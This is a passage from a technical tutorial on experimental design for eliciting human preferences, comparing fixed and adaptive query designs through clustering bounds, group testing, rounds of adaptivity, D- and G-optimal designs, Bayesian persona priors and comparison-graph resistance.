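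Showing a judge more replies at once also reduces the number of questions. In *Clustering with Non-adaptive Subset Queries*, Black, Lee and colleagues (2024) let the learner show a set of any size and ask how many groups it contains. The number of fixed questions then grows only slightly faster than $n$, but some of them cover a large share of the items, too many for a person to read. If a judge can look at only $s$ replies at a time, one question reveals no more than $s(s-1)/2$ questions about pairs would. With five replies, that is ten pairs, so a learner who must be certain of the groups still needs at least 49,950 questions. With 31 replies, the minimum drops to 1,075. Black, Mazumdar and Saha prove that a fixed design can match this kind of reduction up to logarithmic factors, for sets of up to $\sqrt{n}$ items.

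Judges who make mistakes further increase the number of questions needed. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, assume that each answer is wrong with probability $p$ and that asking again brings the same answer, so the learner can't correct errors by repetition. This assumption has some empirical support, since they found that taking a majority vote could even increase the errors in several real data sets labelled by crowd workers. Under this assumption, an adaptive learner needs at least on the order of $nk/(1-2p)^2$ questions. The factor $1/(1-2p)^2$ is about 2.8 when judges are wrong 20% of the time and 25 when they are wrong 40% of the time. For two groups, Mazumdar and Saha give a simple fixed design that uses on the order of $n \log n/(1-2p)^4$ questions. Fixing the questions in advance therefore requires moderately more of them when judges are careful, but can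 require far more when judges are close to guessing.

#### Locating one judge's preferences

Learning what a particular judge likes is a similar problem. In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) model items and judges as points in a space of $d$ features. A judge's point is their ideal item, and they prefer whichever of two items is closer to it. With two features, each comparison corresponds to a line across the plane, and the answer shows which side the judge's point is on.

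Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 different patterns, but ten fixed lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions. Most of the patterns can therefore never occur, and the answers provide less than six bits of information instead of ten. An adaptive learner avoids this loss by drawing each new line through the region where earlier answers place the judge.

Massimino and Davenport use this kind of counting to prove a lower bound. Suppose the judge's ideal lies within distance $R$ of the origin, and the learner wants to locate it to within $\varepsilon$, wherever it is. Any fixed set then needs at least

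$$\frac{2}{e} \cdot \frac{R}{\varepsilon} \cdot d$$

comparisons, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Pairs of items drawn at random from a suitable distribution come within a logarithmic factor of this. For ten features, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the minimum is 736 comparisons. An adaptive learner who can find pairs that differ in one feature at a time needs only 100, because ten halvings for each feature are enough. The gap widens as the learner asks for more precision. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the fixed minimum is only 74, which is one reason to ask how precisely the decision requires the judge's preferences.

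These comparisons all come from the same judge, so they don't contradict the earlier result that one comparison from each of many judges can identify an average preference. In that case, the learner doesn't have to estimate any individual judge's preference.

#### One predictor for many groups

A developer may want a single reward model that works for every group of users, not just the average user. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many labelled examples this takes. The learner wants a predictor whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $k$ groups. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the set of available predictors is. In the simplest case, where some available predictor makes no errors in any group, a fixed design needs about $dk/\varepsilon$ examples and an adaptive one about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, leaving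 out constants and logarithms.

For 20 groups, $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these formulas give 40,000 and 2,400. They differ because some groups may be much harder to learn than others, and examples from one group may not help with another. A non-adaptive learner can't find out which groups are hard, so it has to collect as many examples from every group as the hardest might require. An adaptive learner starts with a small sample from each group, trains a predictor, and collects more from the groups where the predictor fails.

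### Questions that cover many possibilities at once

The gap is small when each question helps with many possible conclusions, because the learner then has less need to find the right question.

In some cases, a fixed set needs no more queries than an adaptive one. Suppose judges give numerical ratings, and each rating is a weighted sum of the reply's features plus a normally distributed error of known size. How precisely the learner can estimate the weights then depends on which replies the judges rate, but not on the ratings they give. The learner can therefore work out the best set beforehand and would gain no precision by choosing later queries in light of earlier answers.

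When most of the weights are zero, adaptivity reduces the worst-case squared error by no more than a logarithmic factor. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2013) proves this for a learner who can measure any weighted combination of the unknown numbers. An adaptive learner can find the few features that matter and then concentrate on them, but in the difficult cases the non-zero weights barely stand out from the noise, so the learner has spent most of the budget before knowing where they are.

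#### Testing replies in batches

Group testing finds a few unusual items by testing many together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge can look at a batch and say whether it contains anything harmful. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 replies out of 1,000. Since $T$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^T$ possibilities, no design can find the 10 reliably with fewer than 78 answers.

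An adaptive learner can find the harmful replies with 100 questions. It keeps halving the set until it has isolated one harmful reply, which takes at most ten questions, then removes that reply and starts again with the rest.

A simple fixed design puts each reply into each batch with probability 1/10. After the judge answers, the learner clears every reply that was in a batch with a "no" and treats the rest as harmful. A batch clears a particular harmless reply if it contains that reply and none of the 10 harmful ones, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035. After 188 batches, each harmless reply has about a 0.13% chance of remaining uncleared. With 990 harmless replies, the learner's final list contains the 10 harmful ones and, on average, 1.25 harmless ones. That may be good enough if somebody will check the list. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5%, the learner needs 279 batches,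 which is less than four times the minimum for any design.

The learner's acceptance of a small chance of error is important because a fixed design that must work for every possible set of harmful replies needs a number of batches that grows roughly with the square of the size of that set.

Asking fewer questions can require more reading. Judging 279 batches that average 100 replies each takes about 27,900 readings, whereas judging all 1,000 replies separately takes only 1,000. Batches are therefore a poor choice for people reading text. They save effort only when judging a large batch takes about as much work as judging a single item, as with a laboratory test on mixed blood samples.

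If judges read one reply at a time and sometimes make mistakes, the gap is still small when the learner only wants to know whether any reply is harmful. Zhu and colleagues found that this takes on the order of $K$ readings with an adaptive design and $K \log K$ with a fixed one. Suppose all 1,000 replies are harmless and judges raise a false alarm 10% of the time. One reading of each reply produces about 100 false alarms. An adaptive learner can focus further readings on those 100, but a fixed design must schedule extra readings for all 1,000.

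#### Stopping as soon as two judges disagree

Brody, Diwan and colleagues (2026), in *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem*, consider a learner who asks judges one at a time until two of them disagree. The learner knows each judge's chance of saying yes and wants to ask as few questions as possible. Brody and colleagues prove that the gap is exactly 1.2 when the learner can ask the same judge repeatedly and get a fresh answer each time.

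Their example has two judges, one who always says no and one who says yes half the time. The best fixed order asks the first judge once and then asks the second until the answer is yes, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 questions on average. An adaptive learner starts with the second judge. If the answer is yes, the learner asks the first judge and finishes in two questions. If it is no, the learner keeps asking the second judge and finishes in three questions on average. The overall average is 2.5, so the fixed order takes 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 times as many questions. Brody and colleagues report that earlier work found almost the same gap when there are many judges and each answers only once.

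This is a weaker restriction than a fixed design because the learner still reads each answer before deciding whether to continue, even though the order is fixed. If 400 judges each say yes half the time, a learner who can stop early needs about three answers on average to find a disagreement. A learner who sends out one batch collects every answer in it. A batch of 11 judges would reveal a disagreement 99.9% of the time, but only a batch of all 400 could establish that they were unanimous. So before applying a small gap from the literature, the learner should check whether "non-adaptive" allows early stopping.

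### What a second or third round recovers

A learner can use a few rounds instead of one or hundreds. In the search for the agent's mistake, the learner can first ask about every 32nd step, which takes 31 questions and narrows the search to a block of 32 steps. A second round of 31 questions then finds the mistake, for a total of 62 questions, compared with 1,023 in one round.

Sorting 1,000 replies into 10 groups works in a similar way. In the first round, the learner divides the replies into 20 blocks of 50 and asks about every pair within each block, which takes 24,500 questions. This sorts each block into at most 10 groups. In the second round, the learner picks one representative from each group and asks about every pair of representatives from different blocks. This takes at most 19,000 questions, so the two rounds take at most 43,500. With three rounds, the learner can start with 40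 smaller blocks and merge them in two stages.

| Rounds | Finding the mistake among 1,024 steps | Sorting 1,000 replies into 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 499,500 |
| 2 | 62 | 43,500 |
| 3 | 28 | 22,500 |
| 9 or 10 | 10 | 8,955 |

The second round makes by far the largest difference in both problems. Black, Mazumdar and Saha use this block method to prove that, with $r$ rounds, sorting takes at most

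$$8\, n^{1+\frac{1}{2^r-1}}\; k^{1-\frac{1}{2^r-1}}$$

questions. The power of $n$ falls from 2 in one round to 4/3 in two and 8/7 in three. On the order of $\log\log n$ rounds are enough to reach $nk$, the cost of a fully adaptive design. They also prove that no method can do much better with the same number of rounds, but for more than one round this proof covers only methods that don't use random choices.

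Extra rounds help for a different reason when the learner wants one predictor for many groups of users. A simplified version of an example by Haghtalab and colleagues has 100 groups. One of them takes 1,000 labelled examples to learn, 10 take 100 each, and the other 89 take 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which are which. A fixed design has to collect 1,000 examples from every group, or 100,000 in all. With three rounds, the learner can collect 10 examples from each group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups that are still unsettled, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, the learner does best by collecting 100 examples from every group and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000.

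Three rounds reduce the number of examples from about $dk/\varepsilon$ to about $(d\sqrt{k} + k)/\varepsilon$. In the earlier case of 20 groups, the number falls from 40,000 to about 9,300, and around $\log k$ rounds reduce it to about 2,400. These figures assume that some predictor makes no errors. Without that assumption, the best method that Haghtalab and colleagues give needs around $\sqrt{k}$ rounds to use as few examples as a fully adaptive method, and they argue that using far fewer rounds would require a new kind of algorithm.

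Haghtalab and colleagues credit Agarwal, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna with the first systematic account of this trade-off, in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (2017). That paper is about finding which of $n$ coins are most likely to land heads, a simple model of picking the best replies from noisy judgements. The number of rounds needed to match a fully adaptive design in the worst case grows as $\log^* n$, the number of times you must take the logarithm of $n$ before the result is at most 1. Five rounds are enough for any realistic $n$.

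### Deciding whether a fixed design is affordable

A large gap doesn't always rule out a fixed design. Suppose the learner in the running example wants to sort the 20 replies into four groups. An adaptive design would need at most 19 + 18 + 17 = 54 same-or-different questions, and a fixed design needs all 190, so the gap is a factor of about 3.5. But with 400 judges the learner can ask about every pair twice, and may prefer that to organising several rounds.

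1. Count the possible conclusions, take the logarithm to base 2, and divide by the information in one answer. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 replies, which is 61 bits. If judges are wrong in 30% of comparisons, each answer carries about 0.12 bits, so a learner who wants to be almost certain of the full order needs about 515 answers. With 400 judges this is out of reach even for an adaptive design, and the learner has to settle for less. Picking the best reply takes only 4.3 bits, or about 36 answers. This is a minimum and the real number may be much higher, but it doesn't rule the goal out.

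2. Look for questions that nothing else can replace. For each query, the learner asks whether two possible conclusions would give the same answers to all the other queries. If so, a fixed design must include that query, and must repeat it if judges make mistakes. Every pair is irreplaceable when sorting into unknown groups. None is when estimating Bradley–Terry scores, as long as the other comparisons still connect all the replies.

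3. Work out the error of an actual design. The formulas above leave out constants, so they are good for comparing designs at very different scales but not for deciding between 300 judges and 400. The learner can invent plausible scores, simulate 400 answers, and see how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion. It is worth repeating this with scores that are closer together than expected.

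4. If the design is too expensive, first see whether a less demanding goal would support the same decision. The learner might ignore rare groups, accept a 5% chance of error or locate preferences less precisely. A different form of question may also help, but the learner should then count reading time as well as answers.

5. If that isn't enough, add a second round before considering a fully adaptive design. No judge has to come back for this, because the second round can go to judges who haven't answered yet.

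## Choosing queries by the information they are expected to give

Two fixed designs of the same size can give estimates of very different precision. A learner with a model of how answers depend on features can calculate in advance how precise each design's estimates will be and pick the best design.

### The information matrix

The calculation is simplest for numerical ratings, where a reply with feature vector $x$ gets a rating of $\theta \cdot x$ plus an independent random error with variance 1, and the learner wants to estimate the $d$ weights in $\theta$. One rating then contributes the matrix $xx^\top$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is feature $j$ times feature $k$. If reply $i$ gets $n_i$ ratings, the contributions add up to the information matrix

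$$V = \sum_i n_i\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

The diagonal of $V^{-1}$ holds the variances of the estimated weights. The predicted rating of any reply $z$ has variance $z^\top V^{-1} z$.

Take the two features detail and formality. Three judges rate a reply with features (1, 0), and two rate a reply with features (1, 1). Then

$$V = 3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{-1} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

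The weight on detail has variance 1/3 and the weight on formality has variance 5/6. All five ratings involve detail, but its variance is not as low as 1/5 because ratings of the second reply mix the two weights without separating them.

For comparisons, $x$ is the difference between the two replies' feature vectors. According to the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, one comparison under the Bradley–Terry model contributes $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the chance that the judge prefers the first reply. Closely matched replies therefore give more information. The learner doesn't know $p$ in advance, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace $p(1-p)$ with a lower bound that is the same for every pair, which makes their design depend only on the features.

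### Two criteria that lead to the same design

One design may be better for estimating the weight on detail and another for the weight on formality. To choose between them, the learner has to reduce the information matrix to a single number.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $V$. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the weights consistent with the answers, since that volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance among the available queries. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the separate estimates. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses A-optimality to compare language models because it tends to give each model's score a short confidence interval, and offers D-optimality to those who care about all the scores jointly. D-optimality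 doesn't depend on the units, so measuring length in words or in hundreds of words leads to the same design. This isn't generally true of A-optimality.

Suppose a learner has 100 queries and can collect 200 answers. Ninety-nine queries measure feature A and one measures feature B. Under uniform choice, the learner asks each query twice.

| | Uniform choice | Optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about feature A | 198 | 100 |
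| Answers about feature B | 2 | 100 |
| Variance of the weight on A | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the weight on B | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Determinant of $V$ | 396 | 10,000 |

The optimal design nearly doubles the variance for A, from 1/198 to 1/100, but divides the variance for B by 50. It is both D-optimal and G-optimal. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria always agree if the learner can divide the answers among the queries in any proportions.

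To see why, let $\pi_i$ be the share of answers that go to query $i$, and write

$$V_\pi = \sum_i \pi_i\, x_i x_i^\top, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} x_i.$$

With $n$ answers, the prediction variance for query $i$ is $v_i/n$. The proof rests on two facts about $v_i$.

The average of the $v_i$, weighted by the shares, is $d$ for every design:

$$\sum_i \pi_i v_i = \operatorname{tr}\Big(V_\pi^{-1} \sum_i \pi_i\, x_i x_i^\top\Big) = \operatorname{tr}(I) = d.$$

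No design can therefore bring the largest $v_i$ below $d$. Under uniform choice in the example, $v$ is 1/0.99 for each query about A and 100 for the query about B. The weighted average is 0.99 × (1/0.99) + 0.01 × 100 = 2, the number of features.

$v_i$ is the rate at which $\log\det V_\pi$ grows as the learner adds weight to query $i$. If some query has a $v_i$ above $d$, the learner can raise the determinant by shifting weight to it from the others. A D-optimal design cannot be improved this way, so its largest $v_i$ is exactly $d$ and it is also G-optimal. The converse holds because $\log\det V_\pi$ is concave in the shares, so a design that no small shift of weight can improve is D-optimal.

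The largest prediction variance under an optimal design is therefore $d/n$, regardless of how many queries are available. With ten features and 400 ratings, this variance is 0.025 and the standard error is about 0.16.

A learner should still check that the largest variance is the right thing to minimise. In the example, the average variance over the 100 queries is 0.01 under both designs, because uniform choice predicts 99 of the queries better and one much worse. The lowest possible average is about 0.006, which takes 182 answers about A and 18 about B. The 100–100 split makes sense if B marks, say, a rare but dangerous kind of request. If B is just an oddity affecting 1% of replies, 18 answers are enough. Mukherjee and colleagues mention the average as a possible objective but leave it for future work.

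### From features to a list of queries

In practice, the learner computes and uses an optimal design in five steps.

1. **Compute a vector for each query.** Mukherjee and colleagues used a language model to turn each question and each reply into 768 numbers, and reduced these to 6 or 10 by random projection. They then multiplied every question number by every reply number, which gives 36 or 100 features.

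2. **Find the best shares.** Maximising $\log\det V_\pi$ is a convex problem, so general-purpose software can solve it. Mukherjee and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for 100 questions and 50 seconds for 800. For larger pools, the learner can use the Frank–Wolfe method. It starts from any shares that make $V_\pi$ invertible, computes $v_i$ for every query, and moves weight to the query with the largest $v_i$, taking it from all the queries in proportion to their current shares. The amount it moves is whatever raises the determinant most. It then repeats this until the largest $v_i$ is close to $d$. In the 100-query example, starting from uniform shares, the first step moves 49.5% of the weight to the query about B and reaches the optimum immediately.

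3. **Turn the shares into whole numbers of queries.** There is always an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different queries, so rounding every non-zero count up adds at most that many answers. With ten features this is 55. A learner with 400 judges can compute the design for 345 answers and be sure that the rounded list fits. With 100 features the limit is 5,050, which is no help on a small budget. The learner can then draw queries at random according to their shares. In the 100-query example, a random draw would typically give B between 93 and 107 of the 200 answers.

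4. **Collect the answers.** The list stays the same throughout.

5. **Fit the weights.** The learner uses least squares for ratings and maximum likelihood for comparisons. If there are few answers, a small penalty on large weights ensures that the fit has a solution.

Even Frank–Wolfe becomes slow when there are very many possible sets of replies to query. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 replies out of 100, and each step has to check all of them. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) checks only a random sample of the sets at each step. Each step adds at most one new set to the design, so the final list of sets stays short.

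### How much an optimal design saves

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to queries that show a judge several replies at once. Each query contributes several vectors, one per reply if the judge rates the replies and one per pair if the judge ranks them. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $A_i$, the information matrix becomes $V_\pi = \sum_i \pi_i A_i A_i^\top$, and $\operatorname{tr}(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} A_i)$ replaces $v_i$. The smallest possible value of its maximum is still $d$, by the same argument.

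For ratings, they prove that the largest squared prediction error of a query, summed over its replies, is at most of order $d^2/n$. A factor of $d/n$ comes from the theorem, and the other $d$ comes from bounding the error in all directions at once. This second factor shrinks to a logarithm if the learner only needs to predict a limited number of replies. For rankings of $K$ replies, the bound has an extra factor of $K^6$, which they say may be too pessimistic.

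Uniform choice can do far worse. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with $L$ questions, only one of which reveals anything about one of the features. The same proof then gives a bound of order $dL/n$, which is $L/d$ times the bound for the optimal design. In the 100-query example this ratio is 100/2 = 50, which is also the ratio of the two variances for feature B. These examples are extreme, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that uniform choice is often competitive when the features cover the space fairly evenly.

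The experiments measured how many pairs of replies each method put in the wrong order. The alternatives to the optimal design were uniform choice, a design based on the average feature vector of each question's replies, a method that picks questions from different clusters, and an earlier greedy method. The table shows how many answers the best alternative used to reach its lowest error, and how many the optimal design needed to match that error.

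| Questions | Replies per question | Features | Optimal design | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 randomly generated | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| 2,000 from the Nectar data set | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| 2,000 from an Anthropic data set | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

An "answer" here is a simulated ranking of all the replies to one question. For the two real data sets, the researchers fitted a weight vector to the recorded preferences and used it to generate new rankings. The simulated rankings therefore depended on exactly the features the design used and followed exactly the model the analysis assumed. Reducing 768 numbers to 6 or 10 may discard much of what real judges respond to, but the experiments couldn't reveal any harm from that. The threefold savings are best read as what a learner can hope for when the features are right.

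Mukherjee and colleagues also don't prove a matching lower bound, so a better fixed design may exist. Thekumparampil and colleagues extended the method to sets drawn from one large pool but didn't prove a lower bound either. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies D-optimal design to an agent that learns a task from human preferences. The agent collects a batch of pairs of attempts, and the design then determines which pairs a person should compare.

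*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a lower bound, but for adaptive designs. Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong criteria when the goal is only to learn which reply in each pair is better. Suppose the confidence interval for one score difference runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and another runs from −0.2 to 0.4. A G-optimal learner would choose queries to narrow the first interval because it is wider, even though the sign of that difference is already settled. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's standard error by the absolute value of its score difference. A learner with a fixed design can't do this because the score differences aren't known in advance.

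A fixed design can need many more answers than an adaptive one when the learner only wants the best reply. *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (Gupta, Saha and Katariya, 2021) compared a fixed sequence of queries, chosen by a criterion much like G-optimality, with a sequence updated in batches. The updated sequence needed up to 12 times fewer answers. Even the fixed sequence could stop early, which a single batch can't.

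These designs all aim to estimate preferences accurately, but Han and colleagues choose comparisons based on how they affect the system trained on them.

### Averaging over predicted answers

A D-optimal design for ratings makes no use of what the learner expects judges to say. A Bayesian fixed design does. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state of affairs, together with predicted answers in each. For any set of questions $I$, it can then calculate how uncertain it expects to be about its target $Z$ after hearing the answers $Y_I$:

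$$\mathbb{E}[U(Z \mid Y_I)] = \sum_{y} P(Y_I = y)\; U(Z \mid Y_I = y).$$

Here $U$ is a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, and the sum covers every combination of answers the judges might give. The learner picks the set with the lowest total. In the linear rating model with normal errors and a normal prior, the remaining uncertainty about the weights does not depend on the answers. The Bayesian design then adds a term for the prior to the information matrix and maximises the determinant of the result, so it is close to a D-optimal design when there are many answers.

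A small example shows the method at work. A judge is equally likely to prefer short formal, short casual, long formal or long casual replies, so the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the judge's type. It has four yes-or-no questions:

- whether the judge prefers short replies;
- the same question in other words;
- whether the judge's favourite kind is short and formal;
- whether the judge's favourite kind is long and formal.

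Either question about length leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and either question about a favourite kind leaves 1.19 bits. A learner who has chosen one question about length gains nothing from the other, but adding a question about a favourite kind reduces the expected uncertainty to 0.5 bits. Identifying the type for certain takes three questions in a fixed design but two in an adaptive one, where the answer about length determines which favourite to ask about.

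When there are many questions to choose from, the learner can't check every possible set. Greedy selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the expected uncertainty. It chooses all the questions before anyone answers.

Greedy selection has a performance guarantee in some problems but not in general. For D-optimality, Stanford's slides give the gain from one more comparison as $\log(1 + w\,x^\top \Sigma\, x)$, where $w = p(1-p)$ and $\Sigma$ describes the current uncertainty about the weights. This gain can only shrink as the learner adds other queries, so by a standard result in optimisation, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible total gain. For other targets, a question can become more valuable when combined with another. Suppose a judge will like a new reply exactly when the judge's answers to two other questions agree,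 and each of those answers is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Together the two answers determine whether the judge will like the reply, but neither is informative alone, so greedy selection may never pick these questions.

#### Predicted answers from AI personas

In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to predict answers to 91 four-option survey questions about values. For each of 2,058 personas, which are descriptions of real people in the United States, the model predicted the probability of each answer. The prior is that a new person responds like one of these personas, and each answer the person gives makes some personas more likely and others less so. The researchers chose five questions at random and tried to predict people's answers to them by asking some of the other 86.

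They selected the fixed set greedily and proved no guarantee for it. Their adaptive method was also greedy, but it chose each question after seeing the person's earlier answers. They tested both methods on simulated people whose answers came from the personas and on 17,692 real survey respondents. For the real respondents, they first adjusted the personas' prior probabilities using data from about 70,000 other people. The table shows the log loss, which is lower when a method gives the person's actual answer a higher probability. Giving all four answers equal probability results in a log loss of 1.386.

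| Questions asked | Simulated people, fixed | Simulated people, adaptive | Real people, fixed | Real people, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.104 | 1.089 | 1.039 | 1.019 |
| 10 | 1.094 | 1.068 | 1.020 | 1.006 |
| 15 | 1.080 | 1.055 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| 20 | 1.074 | 1.043 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 1.057 | 1.026 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 1.029 | 1.011 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| 86 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

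For simulated people, whose answers do follow the prior, adaptive questioning is better than the fixed set until the questions run out. It does about as well with 15 questions as the fixed set does with 30. At 20 questions, the fixed set has a log loss of 1.074, the same as questions picked at random for each person.

For real people, adaptive questioning predicts better with 5 or 10 questions, but the fixed set predicts better from 15 questions on. The fixed set of 20 gives the best predictions in the experiment, better than asking all 86 questions.

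These differences are small. A log loss of 0.977 means the method typically gave the actual answer a probability of 37.6%, compared with 36.8% for adaptive questioning. The standard errors are about 0.002, but they cover only variation between people. All the results use the same five target questions, and the crossover might come earlier, later or not at all with five others.

Each person in this experiment answered at least five questions, so the results apply most directly to learners who can ask each judge several questions. When each judge answers only once, as in the running example, the learner would need a prior over something the judges share, such as the scores of the 20 replies.

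### When the features or predictions are wrong

An optimal design collects information only about the features it includes. If the learner in the 100-query example hadn't recorded feature B, the query about B would have a feature vector of zero, and the optimal design would leave it out, whereas uniform choice would have included it twice.

An optimal design can also use too few distinct queries to reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose judges rate replies whose length runs from −1 (very short) to 1 (very long), and the learner assumes that ratings rise or fall in a straight line with length. The optimal design collects 100 of the 200 answers at each end and none in the middle. If judges actually give medium replies an average rating of 1 and very short or very long ones 0, the fitted line will be close to 0 everywhere. The learner will predict about 0 for a medium reply, with a standard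 error of 0.07, and will have no data showing that the prediction is wrong.

The learner can guard against this with only a small increase in variance. If 160 answers go to the two ends and 40 to medium replies, the largest prediction variance under the straight-line model rises from 0.01 to 0.011. The medium replies then score about 1 point above the ends, with a standard error of 0.18, so the learner will notice that the straight line is wrong. More generally, following the optimal design for 80% of the answers and spreading the rest over the pool increases the largest variance by at most a quarter.

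Errors in the predicted answers do more damage because a Bayesian learner uses those answers both to choose questions and to interpret replies. Wang and colleagues' personas all came from the United States, but the survey covers many countries. If no persona resembles a certain group of people, the method matches each of them to whichever persona fits best. This may be why asking all 86 questions gave worse predictions than asking 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that adaptive questioning makes the problem worse, because early answers point to a wrong persona and the method then picks questions that refine the mistake. The questions in a fixed set don't depend on early answers. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

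They did test what happens when the predictions are too confident. They had the language model name a single answer for each persona and question, gave that answer a probability of 90%, and split the other 10% among the remaining three. A persona that gets one answer wrong then becomes 27 times less likely relative to one that gets it right, so a few answers are enough to rule out almost every persona. On real people, the log loss of the fixed set rose from 1.029 with 5 questions to 1.421 with 50, which is worse than giving all four answers equal probability. Adaptive questioning was already worse than equal probability by 20 questions. Making the original predictions less confident than the language model had reported also hurt, but much less, and the log loss stayed between 1.07 and 1.10 for both methods.

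A second round can cause a similar problem in an optimal design. Mukherjee and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 comparisons in which they estimated the weights from the first answers, then used those estimates to design the remaining comparisons. The largest prediction error was 100 when they redesigned after 100 answers and 20 when they redesigned after 400, compared with 16 for a design that stayed fixed throughout. Redesigning after 300 or 400 answers ordered the replies about as well as the fixed design, but redesigning after 100 ordered them worse. A design computed from the true weights, which no real learner has, reduced the error to 9. Knowing the weights would therefore have helped, but in this simulation the learner could not estimate them well enough early enough to benefit.

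## Choosing which pairs of items to compare

Often a learner has no reliable features, and each of the 20 replies has its own score. A fixed design then lists the pairs to compare and how many times judges compare each one. The comparison graph shows this list with a point for each reply and a line for each listed pair. Its shape determines how much comparing one pair helps estimate the score differences in other pairs. With 400 comparisons, a badly shaped graph can make the squared error for some pairs 19 times as large as a good one would.

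### Errors add up like electrical resistance

As a simpler case than voting, suppose each judge reports the difference between two replies' scores, plus an independent error with variance 1. Judges compare replies A and B three times and replies B and C twice, but never compare A with C. The average answer for A and B has variance 1/3, and the average for B and C has variance 1/2. The learner estimates the difference between A and C by adding the two averages, so the estimate has variance 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

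If one more judge compares A with C directly, the learner has two estimates of the same difference, with variances 5/6 and 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance and has variance 1/(6/5 + 1) = 5/11, or about 0.45.

Comparisons combine like electrical resistors. Imagine connecting two replies with a 1-ohm resistor each time judges compare them. Repeated comparisons of a pair are resistors in parallel, and a route through a third reply puts resistors in series. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the resistance a meter would measure between replies $i$ and $j$. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers, the estimated difference between the two scores has variance $\sigma^2 R_{ij}$. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, build on this known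 result and note that an extra comparison never increases any effective resistance.

For larger graphs, a program can compute the resistances from the graph Laplacian $L$. Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the number of comparisons that involve a reply, and each other entry is minus the number of times judges compare two replies. For the original five comparisons of A, B and C,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}3&-3&0\\-3&5&-2\\0&-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

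This is the information matrix for queries whose feature vectors have 1 for one reply, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Its rows add up to zero because comparisons can't reveal a number added to every score. The Laplacian therefore has no ordinary inverse, and the program uses the pseudo-inverse $L^+$, which ignores that common shift:

$$R_{ij} = L^+_{ii} + L^+_{jj} - 2L^+_{ij}.$$

### Six ways to spend 400 comparisons

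The table gives the squared error of the estimated difference between two replies, in units of the noise variance. It assumes the learner divides the 400 comparisons equally among the pairs on the list.

| Design | Different pairs | Comparisons per pair | Average squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Four partners for each reply | 40 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
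| Every reply against one reference | 19 | 21 | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| Ring | 20 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Two groups of ten, joined by one pair | 91 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Chain | 19 | 21 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Neighbours on the chain have a squared error of about 0.05, the same as any pair in the first design. The average squared error over the 400 comparisons that judges make is 19/400, or about 0.05, for every connected graph. The designs differ in how well they measure the pairs that judges don't compare directly. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the largest error falls to this average, so the design is also D-optimal and G-optimal.

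Using one reference reply is popular when a new system has to beat an old one. Under equal noise, it has no statistical advantage even for that purpose. The estimated difference between the reference and any other reply has a squared error of 0.05, the same as when comparing every pair. The squared error is twice as large between two non-reference replies, because the estimate has to go through the reference.

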